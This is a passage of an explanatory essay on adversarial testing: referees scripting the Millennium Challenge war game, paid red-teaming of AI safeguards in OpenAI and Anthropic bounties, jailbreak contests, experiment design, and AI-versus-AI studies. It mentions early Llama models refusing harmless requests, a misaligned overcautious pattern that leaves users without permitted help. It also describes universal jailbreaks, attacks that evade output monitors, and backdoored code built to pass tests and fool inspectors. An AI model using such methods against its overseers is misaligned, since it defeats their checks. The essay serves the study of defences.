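The software also doesn't explain why blue's staff failed to see the strike coming. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, said at the briefing that he had known about it in advance and wondered why they did not. The game tested, among other ideas, a method of combining intelligence to predict an enemy's actions, which Cash said had "obviously" failed. According to Van Riper, a blue intelligence summary written before the game had noted that red seemed to be training for a coordinated strike on an important American ship.

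Van Riper was a capable opponent, but his success doesn't measure a capability gap, because he also had surprise on his side and his targets were badly placed and partly defenceless. He wrote his report while angry about how the controllers had treated him, but it reproduces several of their messages, and the command's own final report largely confirmed his main complaint. In a passage Zenko quotes from that final report, the command admitted that the controllers restricted red until "the end state was scripted", which ensured a blue victory. Kernan had denied at the briefing that the command had decided anything in advance.

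### When designers act as referees

Cash told reporters that his directorate had both developed the ideas being tested and designed the experiment. Joint Forces Command then ran the game, ruled on its battles and assessed the results. This arrangement could cause trouble even if the staff were honest. Each restriction on red had a practical reason, such as a shortage of staff or a deadline for using the aircraft. But the moves that most disrupted the schedule were often the ones that threatened the new way of fighting, so the controllers kept removing the best tests of it.

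The controllers' main mistake was taking over red's decisions, not refloating the fleet. A game that ended after ten minutes would have shown little about the remaining three weeks, and Zenko reports that blue learned from its defeat and fought off red's next attacks. But once the controllers made red's decisions, blue no longer faced an adaptive attacker, and nobody could find out what Van Riper would have tried next or whether blue could have coped.

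The command took some account of the first result. Kernan said that only two of the command's four main ideas were ready to go forward. He held back the method of predicting the enemy and a plan for combining military force with other kinds of pressure. Van Riper had written that the game showed no benefit from either. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, who led the blue team, later set up at least 20 red teams. But outsiders had trouble judging the dispute because Van Riper's report stayed secret for 22 years. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that seeks the release of government records, says the Pentagon took 11 years to answer a request for the report and then released only part of it.

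Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, write that wargaming teachers have long used Millennium Challenge as an example of how not to run a war game. Anderson had served on the red team. Kernan said he would prefer to test such ideas in simulation, where the organisers can stop, reset and try again without wasting the troops' time. That would be better because red could play freely through many rounds, with referees from outside the command recording each result before the reset. The live troops could follow a script afterwards, and nobody would need to treat their success as evidence that the ideas worked.

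## What happens when people are paid to break AI safeguards?

AI developers pay people to keep attacking a model's safeguards and to change tactics when an attack fails. Van Riper could not do this once the controllers had taken over his decisions. The safeguards are the model's training to refuse harmful requests and any separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. A jailbreak is a way of getting an answer that the safeguards should have blocked.

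HackerOne, a company that connects software makers with outside security testers, explains in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that outsiders help find elusive problems, and developers use what they find to improve the safeguards or check that they work. Payment also gives people who find a flaw a reason to report it instead of keeping it secret, as the private group in the RAND study did for years. The practice is still growing. Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched its public contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

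Developers can save money by collecting prompts that have worked before and running the same list against every new version. A fixed list makes versions easy to compare, but it doesn't adapt to the defence, so a model can learn to resist every prompt on it and still be vulnerable to new ones. Attackers who adapt are a harder test. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) held a contest in which more than 500 participants together broke every defence they faced, including ones that had looked almost unbeatable in fixed tests.

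### One system, three levels of protection

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) asked 127 people to attack three versions of an OpenAI system. "IH" stands for instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. A company that builds a service on the model outranks its users, so if the company tells the model never to reveal a PIN, the model should refuse a user who asks for it.

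The experiment used 19 types of rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, avoiding a banned word or answering in a certain format. A short program checked whether each answer broke the rule, so nobody had to judge what counted as a success.

The first version was GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. The second was the same model after extra training on conflicts of this kind, during which an AI attacker kept writing new prompts against it. The third added an output monitor to the trained model, which was another copy of the model that read the conversation and the answer. An attack failed if the monitor spotted a broken rule.

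The attackers were 127 remote workers across the United States. Their education ranged from a high school diploma to a PhD, and about half had a bachelor's degree. Each worker received ten assignments, each with a different type of rule. That would make 1,270 assignments, but the results cover 804 tasks, so some assignments apparently were not attempted or not counted.

| | Original model | After training | After training, with monitor |
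|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 271 | 265 | 268 |
| Average attempts per task | 32.8 | 52.4 | 43.1 |
| Success per task | 36.2% | 11.7% | 7.1% |
| Success per attempt | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The percentages correspond to about 98, 31 and 19 successful tasks. Training clearly helped, since chance could hardly produce a fall from 98 to 31. The evidence for the monitor is weaker. If the tasks were independent and the monitor made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 31 and 19 would still appear about 7% of the time.

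The same paper shows how fixed tests can mislead. The trained model's score on one of OpenAI's internal fixed tests rose from 44% to 100%, so that test can no longer detect any remaining weakness. The workers, on different tasks, still beat the trained model about one time in nine. On fixed tests, the monitor added little protection to the trained model, so a developer with only those tests might have left it out. But the monitor slowed down an AI attacker that learned from its own failures, and people succeeded less often when it was present.

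### Success per task and success per attempt

Success per task estimates how often a person who can keep trying will eventually get through. Success per attempt matters more when repeated attempts are difficult or risky, for instance if the developer closes an account after a few suspicious requests.

Suppose every attempt on a safeguard has an independent 1% chance of success. Someone who can make 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, while someone whose account closes after five attempts has about a 5% chance. The safeguard is equally strong in both cases, so a success rate per task is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts people made.

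In OpenAI's experiment, workers made about 60% more attempts per task against the trained model than against the original, but succeeded only a third as often. Guo and colleagues interpret the additional attempts as greater effort. However, some of the extra attempts may have resulted from the lower success rate, because workers had no reason to keep trying once they succeeded.

With the monitor, the average number of attempts fell from 52 to 43, perhaps because workers gave up sooner. If success were proportional to the number of attempts, this alone would have cut the success rate per task from 11.7% to about 9.6%, nearly half of the fall attributed to the monitor. Discouraging attackers is useful, but it may not work on someone with a stronger motive than these workers had.

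The reported rates per attempt are higher than the other rows of the table imply. Dividing success per task by average attempts gives 1.1%, 0.2% and 0.16%. The researchers probably calculated a rate for each task and averaged those rates, which gives quick successes a lot of weight. If one worker succeeds on the first attempt and another fails 99 times, their average rate is 50%, though only one attempt in 100 succeeded.

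### How the bounty affects effort

Workers earned base pay plus a share of a bounty. For each worker assigned to a particular version and type of rule, OpenAI added $30 to a pool, and everyone who succeeded split it. Most pools had 17 workers and so held $510. If six of the 17 succeeded, about the rate for the original model, each received $85. If only one succeeded, that worker received the full $510.

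A fixed prize of $85 per success would have been worth about $31 on average to someone attacking the original model, but only $6 to someone attacking the trained model with its monitor. Workers would have had good reason to neglect the strongest version, where the researchers most needed them to try hard. With the pool, the average worker could expect about $30 from any version, as long as somebody succeeded.

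Splitting the pool also discourages workers from sharing solutions, as splitting points did in the Build It, Break It, Fix It contests. Guo and colleagues wanted to prevent sharing because it would make individuals look more capable than they were.

The pool can't completely equalise effort, because workers don't know how many others will succeed, and those who doubt their own ability may prefer an easy target with a small reward. The sums are also modest, so the experiment measures what a varied group of people will do for a few hundred dollars.

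### Who enters, and who gives up?

OpenAI assigned workers to targets, but in most contests people choose whether to enter and when to stop. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest that HackerOne ran in September 2025 with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking exercises. Players had to defeat the safeguards of 11 fictional AI services. Of 217 active players, 213 (98%) completed the first task and 74 (34%) completed the last.

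The definition of an active player, anyone who had solved at least one task, almost guarantees the 98%. Another 287 people registered and solved nothing. Some probably never started, and others may have tried and failed. Of everyone who registered, 42% completed the first task, so the success rate among people who attempted it could be anywhere from 42% to nearly 100%. Half of the active players solved something within about 20 minutes of opening their first task, but that figure also leaves out everyone who never succeeded.

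Dropping out matters less for the last task. Of the 217 active players, 170 opened it, and 74 of those solved it while 96 failed. The other 47 never tried. The success rate is 34% of active players, or 44% of those who tried. The 47 who never tried had all solved fewer than ten tasks. Of the 46 players with similarly low totals who did try, only one succeeded. At that rate, the 47 would have added about one success, and the success rate among all active players would still be close to 34%.

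Bozdemir and colleagues interpret the fall from 98% to 34% as a sharp division in skill. That may be right, but nobody measured the players' skill beforehand, and those who solved the most tasks may also have spent the most time. Some players solved the last task in a way its designers had not intended, and the organisers accepted these solutions because they judged only the outcome. These solutions show that even people who build a weakness on purpose may not know every way to exploit it.

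### Thousands of hours against one company's safeguards

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published unusually detailed accounts of its bounties. The bounties tested classifiers, which are separate AI systems trained to recognise and block material that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions.

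For the first bounty, described by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic invited 405 people, gave them ten questions and offered up to $15,000. Anthropic's own summary of the research, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports 183 active participants over two months. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, using usage logs calibrated against participants' own reports. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, a more than twofold range.

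Nobody got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to show someone doing so, but only because an error in the surrounding software kept sending text for a moment after the classifier had flagged the response. Anthropic did not count this against the classifier, though the distinction would not have mattered to an attacker.

The prototype also refused far more requests than later versions did. In February 2025, Anthropic opened an eight-level demonstration to the public. HackerOne reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and that four teams shared $55,000. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, and another did so with a borderline universal jailbreak. The two events show that a previously unbroken safeguard can fail soon after a new group starts testing it. They had different questions and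 participants, so comparing their results doesn't establish whether the system had become weaker.

Later bounties tested four successive designs. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invited applications from experienced red-teamers and people who had shown they could find jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted a flaw as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of eight questions, again with at least half the usual detail.

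| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Quick check, then a thorough one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The final system has the best rate, but the counts are small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk flaws on average. If flaws turned up independently, a system as weak as the first would still have about a 12% chance of showing at most one high-risk flaw, and about a 32% chance of showing no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

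For the last two versions, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants examples of how it would grade their answers, and shifted the rewards towards universal jailbreaks. These changes could have made the later bounties more demanding tests of the safeguards, in which case the improvement is larger than it looks. But people chasing the top reward may have spent less time on partial successes that would have counted as high-risk flaws.

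The researchers also tried to count only genuine attempts, so they excluded users whose requests the classifiers rarely blocked. Some people might have joined for the free access to a model, which would have exploited a loophole in the bounty itself.

The person or team that found the flaw in the final system reported spending 30 hours on it, while all the participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. An attacker working alone should expect to need more than 30 hours, because that figure omits everyone who worked and found nothing. Thousands of users can together put in 1,736 hours in a day, so the total should not reassure a developer with that many users much.

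### What more layers buy

A second check helps only if it catches attacks that the first misses. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of attacks will get past both. Cunningham and colleagues therefore combined a classifier that examines the text with a detector that needs little compute and monitors the guarded model's internal activity. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, these two agreed less than two text classifiers did, and the combination missed fewer attacks than either alone.

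Layered safeguards can also reduce what a successful attacker gains, because the methods that get past them often make the model perform worse. When the researchers tested two attacks on a set of hard science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. They did not find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could develop methods that reduce accuracy less.

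Extra protection can add little to the designer's computing costs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original classifiers added 23.7% to these costs, while the final system adds about 1% and refuses roughly one request in 2,000. Attackers have to work harder for each success, but the bounties can't show that any level of difficulty would stop them all.

The third design shows why. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools. The bounty's participants could not find these flaws, which resemble the invisible flaws that make statistical estimates of how many remain unreliable. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK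 AISI* describes one response, in which US and UK government specialists test versions of the classifiers before release.

People can also disagree about whether a safeguard has failed. In June 2026 a researcher publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic replied that some of the examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic has acknowledged that there is no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Without one, a developer and an attacker can judge the same answer differently.

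A separate jailbreak of Fable 5 had more serious consequences, leading the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned at the start of July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That is a good result against a known attack, but an adaptive attacker would try a different one.

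## How can an experiment separate skill from effort, knowledge and motive?

The players who solved the most tasks in HackerOne's contest may have been the most talented, or they may have worked the longest. Talented seekers also tend to care more about winning, and they usually enjoy breaking systems, so they practise more, learn more tricks and keep going after more failures. A list of winners can't show how much of their success came from talent.

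Extra time alone can look like a large difference in skill. Suppose one group of seekers works for three hours and defeats 30% of the rule sets it attacks. A second group, which scored higher on an ability test, works for six hours. If both groups have the same chance of success in any given hour, the second group fails in both halves of its six hours 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so it succeeds 51% of the time. The abler group's higher success rate is then due entirely to the extra time.

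### A crossed design

A better experiment would use a crossed design, in which every seeker attacks every designer's rules. The organisers might recruit 12 designers and 18 seekers, with each group split equally between low, middle and high skill. Each designer would write rules for the same purpose, such as limiting travel expenses. The seekers would make 216 attacks, 24 for each of the nine combinations of skill levels. All seekers would face the same rules, whereas in most contests people choose their own targets, so a strong seeker who picks hard ones can look weak.

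The organisers should measure skill before the contest and with different tasks. If they simply called the winners skilled, they would be certain to find that skilled seekers win. They can't assign talent at random, but they can control most of the advantages that usually come with it:

- Time. Every attack lasts two hours, or the organisers randomly choose between one hour and four.
- Information. Seekers receive the designer's working notes for a random half of the rule sets.
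- Pay. Seekers earn a flat fee for a random half of their attacks and a bonus for success in the rest.

Each seeker also attacks the rule sets in a random order, because people get better with practice.

Varying time, information and pay shows how much each affects scores. If a bonus raises low-scoring seekers to the level of high-scoring ones, motive was holding them back. If giving them the designer's notes has the same effect, they lacked knowledge. A time limit controls how long people work but not how hard they concentrate, so the organisers should also record how many attempts each person makes. Any advantage that high scorers keep when time, information and pay are equal is better evidence of skill, though some of it could come from years of earlier practice.

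Independent judges should decide whether a loophole seeker has defeated the purpose of the rules. Each designer would write down that purpose before the contest. Two judges who don't know who wrote or attacked the rules would then decide separately whether an act defeated it. The judging in Millennium Challenge wasn't independent, because the command that developed the new way of fighting also ruled on its battles. Automatic judging can also go wrong. The organisers of Build It, Break It, Fix It found that their scoring test accepted ordinary errors as security flaws.

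### A rating model for defeats

The Elo ratings used in chess offer a way to summarise the results. Let *S* be the seeker's rating, *D* the designer's rating, and *h* the protection that the rules give regardless of anyone's wits. A programming language that makes certain mistakes impossible would add to *h*. The model is

P(defeat) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*S* − *D* − *h*)/400))

where the 400 is a convention from chess. A seeker rated 400 points above the designer defeats unprotected rules 1/1.1 = 91% of the time. If *h* is 200, the effective gap shrinks to 200 points and the defeat rate falls to 76%. Between equals, the same protection cuts the defeat rate from 50% to 24%.

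The model makes three strong assumptions. It assumes that only the gap between seeker and designer matters, so an expert seeker does as well against a competent designer as a competent seeker does against a novice, if the two gaps are equal. It also assumes that the protection adds the same difficulty for every seeker, but a lock can stop amateurs without stopping locksmiths. Finally, it assumes that the defeat rate never reaches 0%, although some rules may contain no flaw to find.

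The model also assumes that a point of measured ability always has the same effect. Ability may matter less in some contests, which can look like protection. The last column below shows what would happen if each point of the gap had half the effect.

| Gap between seeker and designer | No protection | Protection of 200 points | No protection, gap counts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 24% | 50% |
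| 200 | 76% | 50% | 64% |
| 400 | 91% | 76% | 76% |
| 800 | 99% | 97% | 91% |

At a gap of 400 points, the last two columns are identical. The design needs several levels of skill because results from a single gap could not show whether the rules were well protected or ability had little effect.

The organisers can't determine the absolute size of *h* from defeat rates either, because adding 100 points to every designer's rating and subtracting 100 from *h* would leave every prediction the same. But they can measure a change in *h* by having each designer write two sets of rules, one with a ready-made safeguard and one without. The designer's skill is the same in both, so any difference in the defeat rate comes from the safeguard.

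### Protection in chess at odds

Chess players measure something similar when they play at odds, where the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. The stronger side corresponds to the seeker, the weaker side to the designer, and the extra material to *h*. Even grandmasters need such odds to have a chance against modern engines.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 slow games that an engine called Leela played without one of its rooks. There was prize money for the human players, whose ratings averaged 2166. Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 71%. Rearranging the rating model gives the effective gap:

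400 × log₁₀(0.71 / 0.29) ≈ 155

Leela therefore performed like a player rated about 2166 + 155 = 2321 in an ordinary game. In the model, this is *S* − *h*, Leela's strength minus the value of the rook. With only 31 games, the true figure could be between about 2220 and 2460.

Comparing two handicaps shows how much more one helps the human player than the other, even if Leela's strength at full material is unknown. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even in slow games with an extra rook and about 2600 with an extra knight, so the rook is worth about 200 rating points more. The knight estimate is based on few slow games. Leela won both of the games played in Jerusalem, but the grandmaster Joel Benjamin was leading 4–3 before the last game of a match in January 2025, according to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical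 match* (2025).

Fast games against one top player give a similar result. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run Leela's odds games, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura lost 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. Those scores correspond to effective gaps of 338 and 130 points, a difference of 208. The close agreement is partly luck, because 30 games leave a margin of about 300 points either way. Nakamura also had the advantage of moving first in more than half of the rook games, and Kaufman upgraded Leela's hardware between the two sets of games.

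Thinking time can matter more than either piece. In 59 fast games against some of the world's top 50 players, Leela performed at a rating of 2909 without a rook, 588 points better than in the slow games. Leela moved quickly in both, so the main difference was that its opponents in the slow games, played in Jerusalem, had 90 minutes each instead of about three. A player rated 588 points above an opponent is expected to score 97%. Ratings for fast and slow play are not strictly comparable, but if time varied in an experiment, researchers could easily mistake its effect for that of skill or protection.

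The protection also varied with the opponent, contrary to the model. In Jerusalem, Leela performed at 2417 against titled players, which implies only about 2210 against the rest. The difference could be chance, but Leela Chess Zero describes it as normal. Leela plays as though its opponents were strong enough to hold it to an even score, so it often allows early draws that weaker players accept.

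Extra material also doesn't protect a player who can't use it. Among players given an extra rook against Leela, all the winners played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by another engine, while some who scored 90% to 92% lost. Similarly, some safeguards against loopholes help only people who know how to use them. For example, the power to audit expense claims does little for an accountant who doesn't know which claims to examine.

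Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a later challenge that offered $300 to the first strong player to beat Leela over a series of fast games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so the organiser allowed an extra second per move. Its performance then fell by more than 100 points, but the players had also been practising. The grandmaster Jeffery Xiong lost overall on his first day but eventually won the prize with a total score of 20–14. He said that earlier practice against similar versions had helped. Draws were fairly easy to get but did little to help a player win the prize, so the prize also affected how people played. Nobody assigned time or practice at random, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

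### How many attempts are enough?

Even a well-designed experiment can be too small. Suppose the organisers want to distinguish a defeat rate of 30% from one of 50%, which is a difference of 147 rating points. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p* is their average, the number of attempts needed in each group is

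*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

which comes to about 93. Smaller differences need far more attempts. Distinguishing 40% from 50%, for example, takes about 388 in each group.

These figures assume that attempts are independent, as if a different person made each one. But someone who has defeated one rule set is more likely to defeat the next. If each seeker makes *m* attempts and the correlation between their outcomes is *r*, the organisers must multiply the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With ten attempts each and a weak correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 177 attempts instead of 93.

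The example with 18 seekers would therefore be much too small. Its six high-skill seekers would make 12 attacks each, or 72 in total, but a reliable comparison with the low-skill group would need about 196, which would take 17 seekers at each level. Comparing designers requires a similar adjustment, because attacks on the same rules tend to succeed or fail together. If 18 seekers attack each rule set and the correlation is again 0.1, the organisers need 14 designers at each level, not four.

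Experts are expensive, and few experiments reach this size. Existing studies instead vary one or two of the conditions and hold some of the others fixed.

### Changing what seekers face and what they know

Two studies randomised both protection and information. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes one of them, a laboratory experiment in which 132 professional red-teamers tried to break into a simulated company network. To keep other conditions the same, the researchers gave each participant an identical copy of the network, with the same tools and the same vulnerable machines, and a day to work on it alone. Participants could request extra software beforehand, and everyone then received it. The researchers did not tell employers how anyone had performed, so participants had little professional reason to differ in how seriously they took the task.

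For some participants, the researchers added 50 decoys to the network's 50 real machines. The decoys looked genuine in a scan, but no attack on them could succeed. Independently of this, the researchers warned some participants that there might be deception on the network. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed 123 participants and counted the successful attacks that each reported:

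| Average successful attacks reported | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| Decoys | 2.3 | 1.9 |

The decoys made a large difference that was unlikely to be due to chance. The fall from 8.4 to 4.8 after a warning alone is less certain. The exact sizes of the effects are doubtful, because the paper gives an average of 1.4 for the two decoy groups combined, which can't be right if their separate averages are 2.3 and 1.9. Other measures show a similar pattern. Screen recordings showed 13 people taking valuable files when there were no decoys and six when there were, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

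The warning was true for the participants who faced decoys, but it didn't help them. They knew that a trap might exist but not where it was. They reached their first decoy after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned participants, and aimed about twice as many attacks at decoys. One wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception".

More exact information does help. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested this in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* with 1,557 people in Kenya, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks they could earn money if the app guessed from their calls and texts that they had a high income. The app's formula rewarded outgoing calls, for instance, because high earners made more of them, so making extra calls to look rich was a loophole.

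The researchers randomly chose who saw the formula. People who did not see it tended to guess wrong, making fewer calls and sending more texts when the formula rewarded the opposite. Those who saw it changed their habits in the rewarded direction on average, though chance could explain the change in any single habit. Across all the traits the app predicted, the average error of an ordinary formula rose from $4.00 to $4.93 when people could see it.

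The researchers also tested a formula designed to resist gaming. They had first paid people to change one randomly chosen habit at a time, to find out how hard each was to change. In their model, a person changes a habit by

change = γβ / α

where β is the reward for each extra call or text, α measures how hard the habit is to change, and γ is the person's ability to game the system. Outgoing texts had an α of 0.035, compared with 0.591 for outgoing calls, so they were about 17 times easier to change. The ordinary formula deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. Someone with a γ of 1 should therefore send about 11 fewer texts a week, but make only one extra call in response to a reward of 0.625 cents per call. The resistant formula cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents, which reduces the expected change to about three texts. When people could see this formula, its error was $4.31,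 about 13% lower than the ordinary formula's.

This experiment comes closer than most to measuring differences between seekers. Before it began, the researchers held focus groups to find the best ways to change each habit, then discussed such methods with every participant, which reduced differences in knowledge. They estimated that a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability still found gaming 2.5 times easier than a person at the 10th. People who reported advanced technical skills found it only about 10% easier than the others, so this kind of skill explains little of the variation in gaming ability.

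The rest can't be called talent, because the researchers inferred γ from how much people changed their habits when paid to do so. Someone with more free time or more need for the money would appear to have more ability. The researchers also heavily shrank their estimates for individuals to reduce noise, and the figure of 2.5 depends partly on how much they shrank them.

The Tularosa study has a similar problem with its measures of general ability. The red-teamers' scores on tests of abstract reasoning and working memory did not differ detectably from those of college students. Their expertise may therefore consist mostly of knowledge and experience, or the tests may not have measured the relevant talent. The 2019 paper deferred the question of whether higher scorers had more success.

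Neither study compared designers of differing skill, but Björkegren and colleagues asked a mixed group of 177 people, from researchers with doctorates to online workers, to predict how much Kenyans would change each habit. The group overestimated how easy the habits were to change, but the correlation between the predicted and measured difficulties was 0.75. A designer who can't predict exactly how people will game a rule may still have a good idea of which parts are easiest to game.

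### When the seeker knows more than the judge

In some contests the seeker has to persuade a less knowledgeable judge. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments of this kind at OpenAI in late 2019. Two people who understood a difficult physics question debated it in front of a judge who did not. One argued honestly for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The researchers wanted rules under which the judge would pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

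The experimenters kept changing the rules as dishonest debaters found ways around them. In free-form debates, these debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weakest claims. Even intelligent, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the right answer. In these debates, effort and motive didn't make up for the judges' lack of knowledge.

The researchers next focused each round on a single disputed claim. The dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording. One question involved a floating iceberg with air trapped inside. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air or the ice alone, and a debater could switch between meanings depending on which claim was under attack. An honest debater with 250 characters available struggled to explain the trick to someone who had just learned the terms.

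To prevent this, the researchers let debaters cross-examine an earlier version of their opponent, which did not know how the argument had since developed. Software can be copied this way, but human debaters need a substitute. One proposal, which the researchers had not yet tested, gives each debater a partner who waits outside. The partner reads the debate only up to the disputed statement, then answers the same question as the debater. If their answers differ noticeably, the debater has probably changed position to suit the argument.

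Cross-examination seemed to help, but the researchers found another gap in the rules. A dishonest debater could present an argument so large that the honest debater could not find the error in it, even knowing there was one.

Because the debaters' expertise stayed much the same while the rules changed, the experiments mainly tested *h*. They showed how each set of rules failed, but Barnes and colleagues did not report how often each version was defeated. The researchers also did most of the later testing among themselves, so the debaters gained practice as the rules improved. Randomly assigning new debaters to the old and new rules would separate the effect of practice from the effect of the rules.

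An experiment can also use an AI system as the more knowledgeable party. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested a design called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without expert help, and the experts assess the result only at the end. In their early test, non-experts questioned a model about two sets of hard problems, and the method worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well".

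Sandwiching varies knowledge while leaving out a hostile motive. The model in that experiment was not trying to deceive anyone, so the result shows that people can use a more knowledgeable assistant, not that they can restrain one. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to people who describe the software they want in ordinary language and leave a model to build it. It measures success by how close they come to the results of expert supervision. That comparison becomes impossible once no experts are better than the model.

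### Varying the gap between AI models

AI models make the crossed design much easier to run, because researchers can test hundreds of pairings with the same instructions and the same number of attempts. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 combinations of attacker and target. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts to get the target to answer each harmful request. The researchers removed the attackers' own safety training, so no attacker failed because it was unwilling. A model that took no part in the attacks judged the answers.

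Panfilov and colleagues measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They converted each score *p* to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), known as its logit, and defined the gap as the attacker's logit minus the target's. For a typical target, the attacker's success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

An attacker that scores 62% on the test should succeed about 68% of the time against a target that scores 40%. Its success rate falls to 31% against a target that also scores 62%, and to 9% against one that scores 80%.

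This is the rating model in different units. Each unit of the gap equals about 300 rating points, and the −0.79 corresponds to an *h* of about 137 points. But that value of *h* depends on using the same test for both sides. It includes any difference between how well test scores predict attacking and how well they predict resisting attack, so it doesn't measure the safeguards alone.

Four of Meta's earliest Llama models resisted attack far better than expected from their scores. Panfilov and colleagues suspect this was due to safety training, which in at least some of these models was strict enough to block harmless requests too. Later Llama models fit the general trend. Deliberate protection can therefore outweigh a large gap in ability, but developers don't necessarily maintain that protection when they improve a model's general ability.

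The study held attempts and motive fixed better than an experiment with people could, but it did not separate skill from knowledge. A model that scores higher on academic questions usually both knows more and reasons better. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology than with their scores in science, which might reflect skill at persuasion or more knowledge about people.

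Engels gave each model two ratings in the oversight games described at the start, one as the guard and one as the player trying to escape oversight. This avoids assuming that someone good at finding loopholes is equally good at preventing them. Engels then related each rating to general ability with a three-part curve. The rating stays flat while a model is too weak to play the game at all, rises in a straight line as ability increases, and levels off when extra ability no longer helps, as when two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. All three parts appeared in a simple counting game.

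The slopes differed greatly between the four oversight games:

| Game | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve; debaters do not |
| War game about an AI's escape | Guards improve; escapers hardly do |
| Mafia | Both improve, villagers more than the hidden player |
| Hidden back doors in code | Both improve, attackers more than inspectors |

The success rates quoted earlier for these games, from 9.4% to 51.7%, are estimates for the best chain of supervision, in which every step has to succeed, not for single contests. A debate judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing.

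The measurements have weaknesses that would also affect a study of people. General ability was measured by public votes on which chatbot gave the better answer, so a pleasant style could raise a model's rating. Motives were assigned through written instructions to play a part, and one model refused to play the war game.

The back-door game also shows why organisers should record how each attempt fails. An attacker had to alter a program so that it still passed its normal tests, gave a wrong answer to one chosen input, and did not look suspicious to the inspector. More capable models won more often because more of their code worked. Among the back doors that worked, theirs were no better at fooling the inspector, so organisers who counted only wins could have wrongly concluded that these models were more skilled at deception.

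## Do AI systems find the same loopholes as people?

Comparing the loopholes that people and AI systems find in the same rules would test how well people stand in for AI. Panfilov's and Engels's experiments can't show this because they set AI models against other AI models. If AI systems mostly find loopholes that people have already found, rule designers can prepare by studying those. If AI systems find different ones, rules that have held up against people for years may fail quickly.

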